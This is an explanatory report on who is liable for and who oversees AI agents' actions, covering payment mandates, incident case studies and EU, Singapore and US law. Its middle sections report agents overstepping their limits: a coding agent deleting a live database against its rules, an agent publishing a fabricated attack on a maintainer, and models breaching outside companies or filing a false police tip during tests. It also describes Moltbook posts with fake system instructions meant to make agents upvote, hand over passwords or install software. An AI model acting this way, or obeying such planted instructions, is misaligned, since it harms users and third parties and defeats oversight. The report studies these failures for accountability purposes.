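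**If the credential is capped at $300**, the $1,000 charge fails, but the agent may try again with smaller orders. A single-use credential would let it buy one printer for $250. The seller would still not ship it, but the loss would be $250 instead of $1,000. A reusable credential with a $300 limit *per purchase* would not help, because the agent could place four separate orders for $250 each. With a $300 limit on total spending, the second order would fail because it would bring the total to $500.

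The cap doesn't protect the last $250, because the user did ask for one printer at that price. They can get that money back only by complaining that the printer never arrived. In *VCAP-AP2*, a draft technical standard from September, Stone (2026) proposes linking AP2's mandates to delivery checks and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. That would protect the $250 as well.

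The user signed a mandate for one printer at a total of $300 or less, but the agent ordered four for $1,000. Under AP2, the merchant and the credential supplier should both reject the order. If neither checks and the payment goes through, the signed records would prove that the order broke the user's limit and show which companies accepted it.

The records don't determine who pays. AP2's specification doesn't cover dispute handling, and the US comment on exceeded authority could still make the user liable. The user could reply that the bank already had the limit. Under Regulation E, a bank may count as notified once it knows of circumstances that suggest an unauthorised transfer, and a bank that holds a signed $300 limit arguably knows that nobody approved $1,000. The bank could answer that the comment covers only permission the user has withdrawn, or that another company received the mandate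 and never passed it on.

| How the order is paid for | What happens | User's loss without a successful dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card that a thief stole, reported promptly | $1,000 goes through | At most $50 |
| Debit card that the user gave to the agent | $1,000 goes through | Probably $1,000 |
| Single-use credential, $300 maximum | $1,000 fails; one printer may go through | $0 or $250 |
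| Reusable credential, $300 per purchase | Four orders of $250 go through | Probably $1,000 |
| $300 mandate, with the limits checked | $1,000 fails; one printer may go through | $0 or $250 |
| $300 mandate, with the limits ignored | $1,000 goes through | Unsettled |

A company that promised to check a limit and didn't should repay any payment the check would have stopped, because the user has done everything the scheme required of them. Card networks could write this into their contracts without waiting for a new law.

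### Who do banks, consumer groups and regulators think should pay?

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, published a paper in January 2026 after a symposium with technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The association acknowledges that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes and that these mistakes "could be costly". It considers immediate changes to the law unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and suggests private network rules that would cover developers, merchants and banks.

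Banks have an interest in avoiding a law that makes them refund every bad purchase. Still, private rules can go further than the law requires, as the card networks' voluntary protections do. However, a network can change its own rules, and it can't bind an agent developer that uses a different payment system.

Consumer groups are more worried about companies escaping responsibility. In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) urged a congressional committee to reject safe harbours, which would shield companies from liability, because they shift the cost of misconduct onto the people it hurts. It also asked the committee to keep consumers protected as companies introduce agents. In June, Consumer Reports (2026) proposed a standard for AI that includes "Accountability and Remedy". It also argues that lawmakers need to rethink consent, authorisation and liability for agents that can complete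 a purchase alone.

Payment companies admit that the question is open. Visa says purchases with no human present need new liability frameworks. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gears Up to Lead the Agentic AI Commerce Revolution*, a Visa executive gave the example of a customer who asks for a blue bag and an agent that buys a black one. Visa was still working out how its dispute process would handle this. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes the division of losses between merchant, card issuer and agent platform as largely unresolved, except in straightforward cases of fraud.

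The dispute over the bag is harder to resolve than the one over the printers, because no spending limit would catch the mistake. Somebody has to find out what the customer typed and how the agent understood it. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* notes that Visa's rules require payment instructions from the cardholder and require order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. The confirmation would show that the shop sold a black bag, but it might not show that the customer had asked for a blue one.

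US regulators have not settled who bears the loss. FBT Gibbons reports that the CFPB has not directly addressed purchases in which an agent had permission to pay but bought the wrong thing. In August 2025 the bureau began reconsidering who may act as a consumer's representative in obtaining financial data, and whether that representative must put the consumer's interests first. In June 2026 a member of Congress raised the lack of legal certainty about unauthorised agent payments, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026).

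The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has taken a clearer position on agents that work for shops. Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* explains that a retailer is responsible if its agent breaks consumer law, even if another company designed the agent. That position wouldn't help a shopper whose own agent chose the wrong bag.

### Actions that nobody can refund

Some payments have no refund process. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons points out that these payments settle instantly and give the buyer no right to a chargeback. The Consumer Bankers Association expects that agents may choose newer payment systems because they are cheaper. A user who asks for the cheapest printer could save a few dollars but lose the ability to dispute the purchase. Users therefore need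 to be able to restrict how an agent pays as well as how much it spends.

Narrow credentials and signed permissions can work outside payments too. A social network could let an agent publish one post from one account before Friday, and refuse a second post. But the company that enforces such a limit needs a way to check whether an action complies with it. AP2 requires anyone who adds a new type of limit to supply a procedure for evaluating it. Such a procedure is easy to write for "one printer, at most $300" but very hard to write for "nothing that would embarrass my employer".

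A numerical cap also limits harm less when the agent's action isn't a payment. A $300 spending cap keeps the user's loss on a purchase to not much more than $300, but an agent limited to one post could still publish something that gets the user fired. Such losses are also harder to compensate, because no receipt shows the value of a lost job or a deleted family photograph. Card networks charge merchants fees that help pay for cardholder protections, but nobody collects a similar fee on each email an agent sends.

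Before an agent takes these actions, developers and platforms have to build in a way to reverse mistakes. An email service could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a storage service could move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. Neither measure would help once somebody has read a private message, so an agent should need the user's approval before sending anything that sensitive.

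## Where has oversight failed between the parties?

Between January and April 2026, one agent deleted a company's live database, another published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and a new social network for agents filled with spam and scams. In each case, somebody could have prevented much of the damage by setting a simple limit beforehand, but nobody stepped in until the damage was done. In two of the cases, outsiders could not tell who was running the agents.

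### PocketOS: a database gone in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. Cursor, a software company, made the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. When a login credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. It used an API token, a kind of password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete any volume.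 Railway asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke these rules but never exceeded its access. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be right, but a model composes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

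It remains unclear why Cursor's guardrails let this command through, because neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a public statement when The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* appeared. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He adds that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that is supposed to keep agents from changing anything without approval. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had left command approval switched on, which would also matter.

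In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on 29 April, Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token had full power. He writes that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's token was of the widest type, but he concedes that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have saved the database, because if PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live services, a token for that environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. The tokens Crane demanded, limited by *operation* so that one for domains can change only domains, would have solved the problem more reliably.

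Railway also had a safeguard that did not cover the agent's API request. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. A platform can apply this kind of limit without knowing what an agent is for, or even that a request comes from an agent.

| Party | What it could see | What it could have limited | What it did |
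|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The task and the agent's session | Where it stored the token; separate backups | Wrote rules against destructive commands |
| Cursor | The task and the command | Approval before any deletion | Instructed the model not to run such commands |
| Anthropic | The text sent to the model and the command it returned | The model's readiness to produce the command | Nothing publicly known |
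| Railway | A valid request to delete a volume in use | Confirmation, delay, narrower tokens | Carried out the deletion, later restored the data |

Cursor's software had the best chance of detecting that a staging task had turned into a deletion. But the command identified the volume only by a code, which alone did not show that the volume held live data. Railway could look that up, but it didn't know that the agent's task concerned only staging. Nobody could realistically have stopped the agent within nine seconds.

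Railway was also the only party that could reverse the deletion. On Saturday, Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. Railway's chief executive restored the data on Sunday evening from backups that the company keeps for its own emergencies. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. The Deep Dive still mentions a three-month gap, but this probably repeats Crane's description from the day before.

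Meanwhile, people arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of renting to them. The firms at least had a contract with PocketOS, but their customers had none with PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

Railway's new delay doesn't protect against every way of losing data. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer posting as docrocket-mad reported wiping data with a command inside the database, which left the volume in place. Someone explained in a reply that this situation lacked the safeguards of the PocketOS case. The customer didn't blame an agent, but an agent with database access could run the same command.

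### An attack on a volunteer maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, because matplotlib requires every new contribution to involve a human who understands the change. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as facts.

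Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the project. But the rule applied only to matplotlib, so it didn't cover the agent's own blog.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. They had set up the open-source agent OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts, which protected their own personal data, but they took no similar precaution for strangers. They said they sent the agent replies of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment on its work, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

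The operator had also told the agent to blog about its work, so they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. This was a poor way to monitor the agent, because the operator would see a post only when everyone else could. If the software had held each post as a draft until the operator approved it, they would have had a chance to stop the attack. The operator wrote that they had not reviewed the attack post. After the criticism began, they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

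Shambaugh argued at first that no central actor could shut such agents down, which was partly right. The operator switched between models from several providers, and no company saw everything the agent did. One provider might have received the text of the rejection and another the request for a blog post. If one had closed the operator's account, the agent could have continued with the others.

But GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, was better placed to intervene. The agent's code, comments and blog posts all went through GitHub's tools, so GitHub could have suspended the account, though the agent could still have published elsewhere. Deleting the account would also have removed evidence, and Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The agent stopped being active on GitHub after he asked its operator to shut it down.

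The agent may not have acted alone. The activity log Shambaugh compiled shows that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He also noticed that the posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But nobody can verify the operator's story, and the log covers only GitHub. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media is more sceptical, calling MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and such agents overhyped.

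Which control would have helped depends on whether the operator wanted the attack. If the agent acted alone, requiring the operator to review its work before publication might have been enough. An operator who wanted the attack would have approved it, so only the risk of being identified might have discouraged them.

That risk was small. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, and the operator's name is still unknown. He contrasts this with the case of Ars Technica, a technology news site. Its reporter used AI while covering the story and published quotations Shambaugh had never given. Ars Technica withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame, and the publication had a reputation to protect.

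Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to defend himself, because he understood agents and had time to reply publicly the same day. Someone without those advantages might have found the post only when an employer asked about it.

### Moltbook: many agents and few known owners

Moltbook, a forum on which AI agents post and comment while their owners watch, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, or 88 agents per owner (*Hacking Moltbook*). The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI, so people could post as agents.

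*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of agents' posts to estimate how many agents were acting alone. OpenClaw agents normally wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 3.8, 4 and 4.2 hours scores about 0.05, while one with gaps of six minutes, nine hours and half an hour scores well above 1.

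Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, and Li treats these as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests that a person was prompting them, and the rest fell in between. These categories are rough because an unreliable computer can also make an agent post irregularly, and Li found no link between irregular timing and other possible signs of human influence, such as promotional language.

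The best support for the method comes from a security breach that forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. When Moltbook reopened, owners had to log their agents in again, and accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. This is what one would expect if their owners were already paying attention.

A few agents could dominate Moltbook, which had no limit on how fast an account could post. *When Agents Talk*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), reports that one account published 4,999 posts in one minute on 31 January. It was one of two accounts, probably with the same operator, that ran two spam campaigns that day. The second campaign included fake system instructions meant to make other agents upvote and follow. A limit of one post a minute would have reduced the 4,999 posts to one, although an owner with 88 agents could still have published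 88 in that minute.

The platform could see this activity and eventually acted on it. Li found that four closely coordinated accounts wrote about 32% of all comments until Moltbook intervened, and their share then fell to 0.5%. Moltbook could also stop all agents at once, as it did during the shutdown, but only from posting on the site.

This matters because some posts were meant to cause harm outside Moltbook. 10a Labs classified 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful, but most of those were only manipulative in tone, a category that the researchers acknowledge may be too broad. Malicious posts, such as scams or attempts to make agents hand over passwords or install untrusted software, made up 1.48% of all posts. If an agent obeyed such a post, the damage would happen on its owner's computer, where Moltbook couldn't see it. 10a Labs didn't measure how many agents obeyed these posts.

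Moltbook's rules did little to establish who was responsible. Its January terms made agents "responsible for the content they post" and required their owners to monitor them. Software can't answer a complaint or pay for a loss, so a victim needed to find the owner. In March, Meta agreed to buy the site, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Days later, new terms made users fully responsible for their agents, according to Digital Today. The new terms are clearer, but they help a victim only if Moltbook knows who the user is.

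### When the provider is also the user

In 2026, models from several providers also entered outside companies' systems during the providers' own tests. Anthropic disclosed such cases, according to Bot Mutiny (*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). CNN reported a case involving a Meta model (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported others involving Google's Gemini (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). In these tests the provider was also the user, and the intrusion affected an outside platform.

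The false tip in Bot Mutiny's headline was a milder case from the same disclosure. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trying out tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not investigate.

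Giving one company all the oversight tasks removes the gaps between parties, but oversight can still fail if that company doesn't monitor its agents. During a test, an Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police. Anthropic had the instruction, the model and the power to stop the test, so the failure wasn't caused by another company withholding information. Anthropic still took two months to report the tip to the police, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It has since switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring works. The White House's AI task force responded by telling companies to report such incidents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

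### Seven gaps

| Gap | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Split view | No party sees the whole action | Cursor's software had the staging task; Railway had the record of what the volume held |
| Sight without power | The party that sees the harm cannot stop it | Shambaugh could read the attack but not remove it |
| Excess access | A credential allows more than the task needs | A token for web domains could delete a database |
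| Missing operator | Nobody affected can trace the agent to a responsible person | MJ Rathbun's operator remains anonymous |
| Circular responsibility | Each party's contract points to another party | Moltbook's January terms pointed to agents and owners; providers' terms point to users |
| No provider | The operator runs the model on their own machine, so no company can watch it or cut it off | Possible for some OpenClaw agents, not confirmed in these cases |
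| Combined harm | Many agents together cause harm that the record of one agent does not reveal | Coordinated accounts wrote a third of Moltbook's comments |

Closing one of these gaps can leave another open. Everybody knew who was running the agent at PocketOS, but that did not save the database. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts and used them as its operator intended, to submit code and write a blog, so narrower credentials would not have prevented the attack unless they had also required approval for each post.

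*Excess access* is the easiest gap to close because the company that issues a credential can limit what it permits without monitoring anyone. A *split view* is harder to close because two companies must exchange information before the agent acts. In the PocketOS case, a label would have been enough. If Railway's system had returned "this volume is in production" and waited, Cursor's software could have compared the warning with the task.

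A *missing operator* can mean that the victim doesn't know the operator's name, or that nobody does. The victim may not need the name if a platform can pass on a complaint and suspend the agent. Moltbook asked owners to claim their agents through an account on X, but Shambaugh notes that X did not have to verify that account. A complaint could therefore lead to a username that nobody can trace to a person.

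*Circular responsibility* makes this worse, because a victim who does find a company may learn that its terms hold someone else responsible. Even neutral observers can disagree about which company played which role. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists both Cursor and Crane as deployers of the PocketOS agent and Anthropic as its developer.

The evidence for the *no provider* gap is the weakest. Shambaugh says OpenClaw agents use a mixture of commercial and open-source models, but MJ Rathbun's operator mentioned only "multiple models from multiple providers". The case shows how someone can get most of the freedom from oversight that having no provider would give by dividing an agent's work among companies.

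*Combined harm* is hard to prevent because limits usually apply to one account. A platform can cap each agent at one post a minute, but to cap each owner it has to know which agents share an owner. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) faced the same obstacle. Because one person may control several accounts, it treats its results as patterns on the site rather than evidence about independent agents.

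### How common are such failures?

Nobody has published a reliable count of incidents in which oversight failed between the parties to an agent's work. The PocketOS incident is number 1469 in the AI Incident Database, but the database covers AI incidents of every kind. Even with a count of agent failures, calculating a failure rate would require the number of tasks that agents completed. Ten deleted databases would be alarming among 10,000 coding sessions, but much less so among a billion.

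The public records also repeat one another. The AI Incident Database entry on PocketOS consists of press reports, and articles such as TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* rely heavily on Crane's post. Crane wrote the post while his customers were having trouble and after he had contacted lawyers. Railway's reply corrected important parts of it, but most incidents never get a second account.

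Some entries introduce errors. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the length of the outage as 30 hours, but that seems to be how much time had passed when Crane published his post. Full recovery came later.

Reported incidents are probably more dramatic than typical ones. Journalists want to write about a founder who loses a database in nine seconds, while someone whose agent bought the wrong printer just returns it. Companies may also keep embarrassing failures private, and victims may never learn that an agent was involved. These omissions would make the true number of incidents higher than the reported one. But reports can also overcount, as on Moltbook, where people sometimes pass off their own posts as the work of agents.

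*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses a larger sample of 290 reports, but these too are problems that somebody chose to report. Moltbook is the only one of the three main cases with a known total from which to calculate a rate, because 10a Labs classified all 228,684 posts it collected. It classified 1.48% of them as malicious. That rate covers one new, lightly moderated site over 17 days and does not measure how often shopping or coding agents fail.

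The cases therefore cannot show whether failures are becoming more frequent, which of the seven gaps causes the most harm, or whether Cursor's agent is riskier than its competitors. A popular product will appear in more reports even if it is safer per task. To compare products, researchers would need companies to report serious failures, near misses and the number of tasks their agents performed.

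## What monitoring and halting duties does the law already impose?

Few laws require anyone to watch or stop an ordinary AI agent before it causes harm. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, but its main oversight duties cover only "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and don't apply until December 2027. Singapore has written a framework specifically for agents, but it is voluntary. US federal agencies mostly act after something has gone wrong.

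### How the AI Act divides oversight

In the AI Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it and puts it on the market. An agent's provider is therefore its developer, which may not be the company that trained the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the system as separate objects. If a start-up builds a recruitment agent on Claude and a hotel chain uses it to sort applications on a jobs website, Anthropic is responsible for the model, the start-up for the agent and the hotel chain for how it uses the agent.

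The start-up's main oversight duty is in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to monitor it, override its output and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

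The Act contains less on capping. Under one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, systems should have built-in limits that they cannot override, "where appropriate". The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the passage. A limit of 20 rejections a day, enforced outside the model, would fit this description, but recitals don't create duties by themselves.

The hotel chain's duties are in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the main ones:

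- use the system according to the developer's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if following the instructions may still endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report such risks and any serious incidents to the developer and the authorities;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them.

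A breach of Article 26 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

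Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A developer could therefore release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid the rules for a while. Agents change often, though, so the exemption may not last long.

### When a shopping or coding agent falls outside the rules

Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, lists the eight areas covered by Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Buying a printer and fixing a car rental company's software fall outside these areas. An agent sold only for shopping or coding therefore needs no stop button under Article 14, and Article 26 does not require its deployer to monitor it or keep its logs.

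The law is less clear for a general agent that can both buy a printer and rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such a system as high-risk if its developer presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent screening CVs. The Commission would also look at usage policies. Anthropic's policy allows uses in employment and credit if a qualified person reviews the results, so the company could hardly argue that it excludes them.

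The draft could therefore bring many of the best-known agents under Article 14, even when a user only wants to buy a printer. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A deployer can also become a "provider" in law and take on the developer's duties. This may happen if the hotel chain turns a general agent that is not high-risk into a recruitment tool. Under the 2026 amendments, the original developer must then share technical documents and known failure modes, and give access for testing. The developer is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

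Consumers have no deployer duties. The Act's definition of a deployer, which Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who sends an agent to buy a home printer doesn't have to supervise it under the Act, although the developer's contract probably requires them to.

Some rules do apply to ordinary agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's general rules on AI systems and models cover agents, because agents are not a separate legal category. The Act bans AI that manipulates people in ways reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Businesses must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to bring anyone to a particular level.

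Since 2 August 2026, developers must also make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty would help someone who receives an angry message from a coding agent, but not a marketplace trying to identify a shopping agent, because it protects people and an agent at a checkout deals only with software. It also does not require the agent to name its operator.

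### Must deployers carry out the oversight that developers design?

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find a serious gap between Articles 14 and 26. They argue that developers must design oversight measures and explain them to deployers, but that deployers don't have to implement them. They say the deployer's duty to follow instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms", and they read the monitoring duty as passive observation, with suspension only when a risk appears. On this reading, the deployer's only explicit oversight duty is to appoint competent overseers, even though deployers are closest to what the agent does.

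The text of the Act is stricter than this. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the human oversight measures from Article 14. If the start-up's instructions require a recruiter to read every rejection before the agent sends it, a hotel chain that skips this step is not following the instructions and probably breaches Article 26(1).

Article 26(3) supports the same reading. It protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The hotel chain may choose which recruiter carries out the oversight and when, but the wording implies that someone will.

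The criticism still holds where the instructions are vague. If they only tell the deployer to "ensure appropriate human oversight", the hotel chain could appoint one trained manager to supervise 3,000 rejections a week. The manager could argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26(2) includes enough time, but the Act sets no maximum workload and no minimum share of decisions to review. A developer that markets its agent as labour-saving has little reason to write demanding instructions.

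The Commission hasn't resolved how Articles 14 and 26 fit together. Its page on agents doesn't cover the question, and it describes its thinking there as "only preliminary". In its draft guidelines, which cover only classification, it promises separate guidance on the duties of developers and deployers. Sensible guidance would require instructions to state which actions need approval, who can stop the agent and how quickly they must be able to do it.

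Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they question whether the required controls would work. Somebody has to predict what should trigger an automatic kill switch, which is hard when an agent keeps meeting new situations. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to. The hotel chain could stop its agent after 50 wrongful rejections, but the applicants would already have received them, and some might have taken other jobs.

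The overseers also need information that other companies hold. Reed and colleagues write that risks may stay hidden from the business using an AI system because a supplier keeps them confidential, because the supplier doesn't know about them, or because they arise only when several companies' technologies interact. The Act addresses confidentiality by requiring the developer of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. A start-up may struggle to negotiate a good agreement with a company the size of Anthropic, and an agreement can't help with risks that neither company has noticed.

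### What model providers must monitor

The Act has separate rules for *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. Their providers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model belongs in this group.

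A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. The Code requires providers to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must test models with the kinds of tools an agent would use, continue monitoring after release, and restrict or withhold a model if its risks are unacceptable.

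The Code also requires a provider to assign responsibility for this work within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

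These rules have little to do with stopping a particular customer's agent. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk but does not discuss emergency stops. The Code mentions ways to identify agents and monitor incidents without requiring providers to adopt them. A fraudulent web page that misleads 400 shopping agents would probably not count as a systemic risk.

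These duties are already enforceable, unlike the high-risk rules. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Enforcement is divided between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same corporate group made both the agent and its model. It would supervise Anthropic's own browser agent, while a national authority would normally supervise a start-up's agent built on Claude. If the fault might lie in either the agent or the model, both authorities may need to investigate. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office has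 up to four months to say whether it will. That may be reasonable for a design fault, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is already causing harm.

### The platform that the agent visits

The AI Act gives a website no duties over an agent merely because the agent visits it. A marketplace that receives an order from someone else's agent, for example, has neither developed nor deployed that agent. If the hotel chain's agent goes wrong on the jobs website, the chain must inform the developer and the authorities in serious cases, but Article 26 doesn't require it to tell the website.

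The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online intermediaries, fills part of this gap by giving platforms duties about illegal content and, on marketplaces, about sellers. In the printer case, a marketplace that isn't small would have to collect the seller's name, address, identity document and payment details, and make its best efforts to check them, before allowing sales to EU consumers. That might stop the fraudulent seller. The DSA doesn't require the marketplace to question an order for four printers, because an order isn't illegal content.

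The DSA is more useful when an agent publishes something. Every hosting service must let people report illegal content and must handle the reports promptly and carefully. A European in Scott Shambaugh's position could report the agent's post to the company hosting it without knowing who ran the agent. The host would have to assess the complaint, but would not have to remove a post that was unpleasant but legal. Larger platforms must also warn, and then suspend, accounts that frequently post obviously illegal content.

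Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon's store, must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to consumer protection. The assessment must consider how fake or automated use of the service contributes to those risks. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring platforms to monitor visiting agents. The duty would cover a network of agents posting fake reviews, but almost certainly not a single agent's bad purchase.

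When an AI system is part of a very large platform, as Amazon's own shopping agent is, the 2026 amendments make the Commission its supervisor under the AI Act and treat the DSA risk assessment as the starting point. This arrangement doesn't cover an outside agent like Perplexity's, which visits Amazon through a customer's browser and is not part of the platform.

The DSA also forbids governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor everything their users do. This ban protects privacy, and it means any new duty concerning agents would have to be narrow. It would still allow a rule requiring platforms to accept complaints about agents and pass them to the developer, but neither the DSA nor the AI Act contains such a rule.

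### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and treats them as accountable for what their agents do. It recommends that they limit each agent's tools and access in advance, decide which actions need human approval, test and monitor the agent, and prepare a procedure for taking it offline.

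The framework goes further than the AI Act in dividing the work among people. Within an organisation, it assigns separate tasks to senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and the employees who use the agent. Under the framework, organisations should also settle responsibilities with outside parties, such as model developers and suppliers of agent software, possibly by contract. It recommends checking whether human approval still works in practice.

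This advice, unlike the EU's high-risk rules, would have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. But a company that ignores the framework faces no penalty. Contracts can't fully replace an enforceable duty, since a small business has to accept whatever terms a large model provider offers.

### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, holds that AI agents are not independent actors, so a company can't escape responsibility by blaming its agent. Its main power comes from a 1914 law against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertises that its agent always asks before paying, and the agent doesn't, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

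A practice can also be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm. The experiments on approval prompts weaken any argument by a developer that users could have avoided a bad purchase by reading the confirmation screen.

The FTC can act before anyone loses money, because likely harm is enough. But the law sets no advance requirement for companies to keep logs, cap spending or provide a stop button. The FTC has to bring a case, and it generally can't fine a company for a first breach of this law. It can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company disobeys it.

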